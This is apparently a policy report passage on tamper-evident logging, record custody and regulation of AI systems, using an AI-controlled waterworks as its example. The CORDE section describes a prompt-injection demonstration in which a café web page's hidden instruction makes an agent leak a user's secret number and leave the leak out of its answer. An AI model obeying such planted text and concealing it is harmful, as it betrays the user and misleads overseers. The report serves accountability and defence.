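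A more direct remedy is to try to falsify the log. *Assurance of System Safety* describes a proposal by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to counter confirmation bias by starting from the negation of the claim. For a log, assessors would try to show that an administrator can falsify it unnoticed, rather than collect evidence that it is sound. The regulator could give a hired engineer an administrator's password and ask for a change to last night's chlorine readings. If nobody notices within a week, the path is tier 1 at best, even if it was certified at a higher tier. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a better engineer might have succeeded. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues would have testers attack the verification system itself in this way.

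### When safety and security conflict

Safety engineers have good reason to avoid changing certified software, because any change can introduce a fault. Lundteigen lists firmware and operating system upgrades among the changes that need formal review, and notes that even a new alarm setting may require engineers to revise the original hazard analysis. Security engineers, however, want to install patches quickly. *Scaling a Blockchain-based Railway Control System Prototype for Mainline Railways* (2021) argues that software left unchanged becomes less safe over time, because attackers acquire better tools. A waterworks that installed no patches could keep its SIL certificate for years while becoming easier to attack.

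A single combined grade would hide this decline, so the plant should report its safety and security levels separately. It can also design the system to reduce the conflict. The cut-out can have its own sensor, a very short program and no incoming network connection, so that it rarely needs a patch and keeps its certificate for longer. The AI controller's server is more exposed to attack, but if it cannot disable the cut-out, staff can patch the server the same day without repeating the cut-out's safety assessment.

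## What must be recorded by law, and who should hold the records?

The waterworks has so far kept its log because the company or its regulator wanted one. The European Union's AI Act will require logging for high-risk AI systems, including those used as safety components in the supply of water. The Act leaves most of the logs' design to the companies. The rules for aircraft and automated cars are much more specific about what a recorder must store and survive.

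### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its sale, and monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the Act adds a minimum list: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Other high-risk systems have no such list, so the waterworks and its supplier must decide whether a pump command counts as a relevant event.

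The Act divides the duty to keep logs between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Union's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. *Record-Keeping*, a set of draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP, gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26(6). If the controller's log exists only in the waterworks' historian, the supplier has no log under its control to keep.

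These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. The National Law Review includes critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses, which originally had a start date of 2 August 2026. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the dates in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

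One of those standards is ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, which went out for comment as a draft in 2025. Companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply only once the text is final and the EU has cited the standard in the Official Journal.

The amendment may also affect which systems have to keep logs. Under its recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for purposes such as efficiency or automation do not qualify. A supplier could market the waterworks' controller as a way to save chlorine and argue that it is not a safety component. That argument looks weak for a system that doses a disinfectant, but it might succeed for one that only schedules pumps to use cheap electricity.

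### What the Act leaves open

Article 12 mentions neither integrity nor completeness. Taken alone, it might allow a plain text file on a disk where the AI system can rewrite every line. A regulator could argue that such a log does not provide the "level of traceability" that the article also requires, but the article doesn't define that level. Article 15, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against unauthorised third parties. The operator is not a third party, so this requirement does little to stop the operator from editing its own log.

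Zhao observes that Article 12 also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company could comply and still be unable to show that its controller never exceeded the dosing limit.

A law may reasonably leave open which events must be recorded, because a chlorine controller and a program that ranks job applicants produce very different events, and one fixed list would suit neither. It can still require tamper evidence, because a hash chain and an outside checkpoint work equally well whatever the entries contain.

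Six months is also short compared with how long a legal dispute can last. The jury in the Tesla case reached its verdict more than six years after the crash. Six months of the waterworks' minute-by-minute entries would take up about 135 megabytes at 512 bytes each, the entry size in Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype, and ten years' worth would fit on a cheap memory stick. Prompts and written reasoning take more space, but the personal data in old logs are a better reason to delete them than the cost of storage.

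### Aircraft flight recorders

An airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, engine power and the positions of the controls. US rules list 88 parameters for airliners built since August 2002 and require the recorder to keep at least the last 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder stores conversation and other sounds in the cockpit. It keeps the last two hours on many aircraft and the last 25 hours on some newer ones.

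The memory sits in an armoured case and, under current standards, must survive a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C. A beacon helps searchers find it under water. The armour does not stop someone from switching off the recorder. In December 1997, the voice recorder on SilkAir Flight 185 stopped several minutes before the aircraft crashed in Indonesia, and the data recorder stopped later, also before the crash. US investigators thought someone had probably disconnected the voice recorder on purpose, while Indonesia's investigators said the evidence was inconclusive.

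A recorder can also overwrite evidence by accident. In January 2024, an Alaska Airlines aircraft landed safely after a panel blew out, but nobody stopped the voice recorder within two hours, so it recorded over the incident. The waterworks' data historian could lose evidence the same way if it deletes old entries automatically. Staff should be able to suspend deletion with one command after an overdose.

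Airlines routinely check their own flight data for safety problems, but they lose control of the recorders after an accident. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, the country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. In the United States, the airline must preserve the recorders until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody. Investigators then read the recorders' memory themselves, whereas in the Cruise case a company employee played the video.

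Cockpit recordings have extra protection because pilots might otherwise object to being recorded at work. Annex 13 restricts their use outside the investigation, and US law bars the NTSB from publishing the audio, although it can release a transcript of the relevant parts. A similar distinction would suit AI logs. The waterworks could share its flow and chlorine readings freely, but release engineers' notes and the model's prompts only for investigations.

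### Data storage in automated cars

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep their lane and control their speed without the driver watching the road. Each car must have a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, which records a fixed set of events. These include switching the automated system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, the start or end of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a severe failure. Each entry gives the event, the reason where relevant, the date and the time to within a second. The software version must also be identifiable, so an investigator can tell which program was driving.

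The system stores no camera images and no record of why the car steered as it did. Its data can help establish whether the driver or the car was in control, but people can seldom tell from it why the car failed to detect an obstacle.

When its memory is full, the system overwrites the oldest entries first. A footnote in the regulation suggests space for 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use. The waterworks' controller, which logs an entry every minute, would fill that space in under 42 hours. Recording only a short list of events makes a small, durable recorder possible, but the list would have to exclude most of the waterworks' routine entries.

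The data must remain readable after a crash as severe as those in the UN's standard crash tests, even if the car has lost its main power supply. The regulation also requires "adequate protection against manipulation" but does not prescribe signatures or a hash chain. The storage system must be able to signal to the driving system that it is working, which reduces the risk of an unrecorded journey.

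Investigators can read the data through a standard connector, with instructions from the manufacturer, so they should be less likely to have to take the computer apart, as the plaintiffs' expert did in the Tesla case. Access to the data depends on national law. In Germany, traffic authorities can request the data, and the car's keeper must arrange access for anyone who needs the data for a legal claim after an accident. German law requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

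| | Flight recorders | Automated cars (Regulation 157) | High-risk AI (EU AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the record contains | Flight measurements and cockpit sound | Changes of control, emergencies and failures | Events relevant to risk and monitoring |
| How long it lasts | The last 25 hours of flight data | About six months of use, as a suggestion | At least six months |
| What it must survive | Impact, fire and deep water | A standard crash test and loss of main power | Articles 12, 19 and 26 set no test |
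| Protection from tampering | Mainly the sealed case and official custody | "Adequate" protection | Article 12 sets no requirement |
| Who may read it after an accident | Official investigators | Whoever national law allows | Authorities can request it from the provider |

Neither of the older regimes depends much on cryptography. Their recorders sit inside a separate physical object that investigators can seize, and everybody notices the accident. An AI system's log may be spread across several data centres, and a slightly low chlorine dose may go unnoticed for weeks. AI logs therefore need to be tamper-evident from the moment the recorder writes them, because officials may take custody too late.

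### NIST and IETF guidance

Official guidance on monitoring AI systems is still at an early stage. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of the field for NIST, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists problems but sets no requirements. Workshop participants said they lacked standards to monitor against and often didn't know what to measure. They also had difficulty combining logs from systems spread over many machines. According to one of the papers, communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every agent at the same instant.

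Rao and colleagues report that one participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures, but they do not answer the question. The AI Act leaves the same question to regulators when it lets a company hold the only copy of its log.

The IETF has a more specific text. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how AI agents could use existing internet standards to prove their identity and obtain permissions. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and continued it under a new name. In the July 2026 version, Kasselman and the other authors require tamper-evident audit records with at least these contents:

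- the agent's authenticated identity, and the user or system it acts for
- the tool or resource, the action requested, and whether the system allowed it
- the time and an identifier that links related records
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of permission

The minimum omits the details that determine what an action does, such as the recipient of an email in Zhao's example. The waterworks should therefore also record the pump rate, the sensor readings and the pump's receipt number.

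The draft leaves the retention period to each organisation's security policy, and it creates no legal duty because an Internet-Draft is only a work in progress. Otsuka and colleagues rated an earlier version "Partial" in April 2026 and noted that its security sections were unfinished. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) separately proposes a signed record format to accompany the draft. A common format would help a regulator that has to read logs from dozens of suppliers.

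### Four ways to hold the records

A regulator that wants more than the legal minimum must decide who should hold the log. The operator is the obvious choice for daily work, because the control room needs the data within seconds. But someone else should hold enough information to detect whether the operator's copy is false.

| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Staff can use the log immediately | The company can delete it or choose what to show |
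| Third party, such as an auditor or storage company | A deleted or altered copy at the plant no longer destroys the evidence | The third party may depend on the company's fees |
| Regulator | The company cannot withhold what the regulator already has | One break-in exposes every plant's records |
| Several parties with split keys | Nobody can read the stored copy alone | The parties may lose keys or refuse to cooperate |

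Privacy is one reason not to send everything to the regulator. The waterworks' log may contain the names of night staff and their notes, and a hospital's log would contain patients' details. Removing names may not be enough. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of an agent's activities can help an outsider identify its user. They also report that companies may not be able to legally share activity logs containing personal data without consent.

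Companies also want to protect trade secrets. A supplier that has spent years refining the controller's prompt may not want a competitor to obtain it through the regulator. Such concerns can be genuine, but a company can also use them to hide embarrassing records. Some records, such as the pump rate at 02:14, are unlikely to be trade secrets. The regulator should therefore ask which fields are secret and why, and the company should provide the rest.

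Securing a central store of logs is a more serious problem for water companies than for many other businesses, because a record of flows, alarm limits and tank levels would help someone plan an attack. A regulator that held the full logs of 200 waterworks would need better security than any single plant, and public bodies don't always have the budget for it.

The people who examine the data are a bigger cost concern than the data themselves. An hourly checkpoint of 100 bytes adds up to less than a megabyte a year, but participants in NIST's workshops described comprehensive monitoring as a significant cost and said qualified staff were hard to find. If a regulator collects complete logs but never reads them, it takes on the security risk for little benefit.

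### Splitting the key

Split keys can reduce the conflict between independence and secrecy. The recorder encrypts a copy of each entry before sending it to an outside store. Several parties hold shares of the decryption key, and a fixed number must cooperate to read anything.

In the best-known method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the shares are points on a curve. If any two of three parties should be able to recover the key s, the curve is a straight line:

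f(x) = s + ax mod p

Here a is a random number, p is a large prime, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. The company receives f(1), the regulator f(2) and an independent auditor f(3). With toy values of s = 42, a = 15 and p = 97, their shares are 57, 72 and 87. The company and the regulator can subtract 57 from 72 to find a = 15, then subtract 15 from 57 to recover s = 42. The company alone learns nothing about s, because for every possible key there is a line that passes through its share.

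With this arrangement, the regulator and the auditor can open the log after an overdose even if the company objects. The regulator can't read it alone, and the log can still be opened if one share is lost. Requiring all three shares would protect secrecy better, but it would give the company a veto. Requiring two is therefore better for an investigation, as long as the auditor is independent of the company.

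Whoever generates the key could keep a copy. To prevent this, the parties can generate the shares jointly, or use a device that they all trust to erase the original key. Splitting the key doesn't stop someone from deleting the encrypted file, so at least two separate holders need to keep copies of the file. None of these measures corrects a log that was false when the company encrypted it.

At the waterworks, the control room could keep the readable log, a storage company could keep the encrypted copy, and the regulator could keep the hourly checkpoints and the readings from its own chlorine sensor. The regulator would then see an unsafe chlorine level without opening either copy of the log. If it had to investigate, it could check the decrypted log against the checkpoints.

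### Accountable disclosure

Even an investigation may not require people to read the whole log. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) proposes a compromise for AI services that process private data inside a TEE. Under the "confine or declare" principle of its system, CORDE, data derived from a user's input stay inside the TEE unless the system first records a declaration of exactly what it will disclose, to whom and why. The user can inspect these declarations later.

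Suppose an AI agent needs to send a search query to an outside website. The agent's software first submits the declaration to a ledger, which runs in a separate TEE. The software sends the query only after the ledger has stored the declaration and returned a confirmation.

The company that runs the service also runs the ledger, so CORDE has to stop it from hiding declarations. The ledger numbers each user's declarations from 1. When the user requests them with a nonce, the ledger signs a reply containing that nonce and the latest number, n. The user then checks that every entry from 1 to n is present. The company might still try to write declarations to one ledger and show the user another, so the user also checks by attestation that the AI service is tied to the same ledger key that signs the declarations.

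In a demonstration with invented data, a user told an agent a secret reference number and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address. The agent sent it and mentioned only the opening hours in its answer. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the user could find the number in the declaration. The service provider then had a second agent investigate the stored conversation inside the TEE. The second agent identified the web page as the cause in a report that did not reveal the number, and CORDE also declared this report before releasing it.

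Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks that required frequent calls to outside services, and the delay raised the average time by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. They also compared the declarations with records on the receiving side, and all 13,402 requests that arrived matched a declaration one to one. This is stronger evidence of completeness than the ledger's own count, although the team tested only its own system under its own conditions.

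The guarantees depend on sound TEE hardware and correct software. The provider can still make the ledger unavailable, and a user may be unable to tell this from an accidental crash. A provider could also use a secret code to hide information in a declared message. Shiina and colleagues assume that it won't, because the message would remain on record for later scrutiny. This assumption is reasonable for a large company with a reputation to protect, but less so for one facing prosecution over a single incident.

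A regulator could adapt the idea, although CORDE was not designed for this. The waterworks' full log would stay inside a TEE, and an agreed program would run queries on it, such as "What was the highest pump command between 02:00 and 02:30?" Only the answer, 4,800, would leave the machine, without the prompt or the engineers' notes. The company could see from the declarations exactly what the regulator had learned, and the regulator could verify by attestation that the agreed program had produced the answer. The program would also need to check the log against the regulator's checkpoints, and the machine should be in a guarded data centre, not the company's pump house.

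The answers to repeated questions can together reveal more than any single answer. Shiina and colleagues describe this as an open issue for OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, a system that reviews private conversations and discloses only limited safety signals. CORDE records every disclosure but doesn't limit the total. The company and its regulator could agree on a yearly limit on routine questions that wouldn't apply after an accident.

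### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

Some records make sense only to someone who can ask the staff about them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match it.

Embedded evaluators could check many things that an auditor cannot learn from documents. They could run an unannounced test workload to see whether the monitoring covers it, follow an alert to find out who responds, or compare a safety report with the records behind it. They could also ask why a company had left certain transcripts out of an investigation.

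However, working inside the company does not by itself give evaluators a right to raw records. METR's staff worked on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident but could only request data, not search for it themselves. The pledges should therefore be read as promising unrestricted access to logs only if their detailed terms say so. Those terms should let evaluators run their own searches, copy records to a place the company does not control, and publish any refusal of a request.

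Evaluators who start working after an incident also need to know whether the company has edited or deleted entries, so their organisation should receive regular checkpoints from the start.
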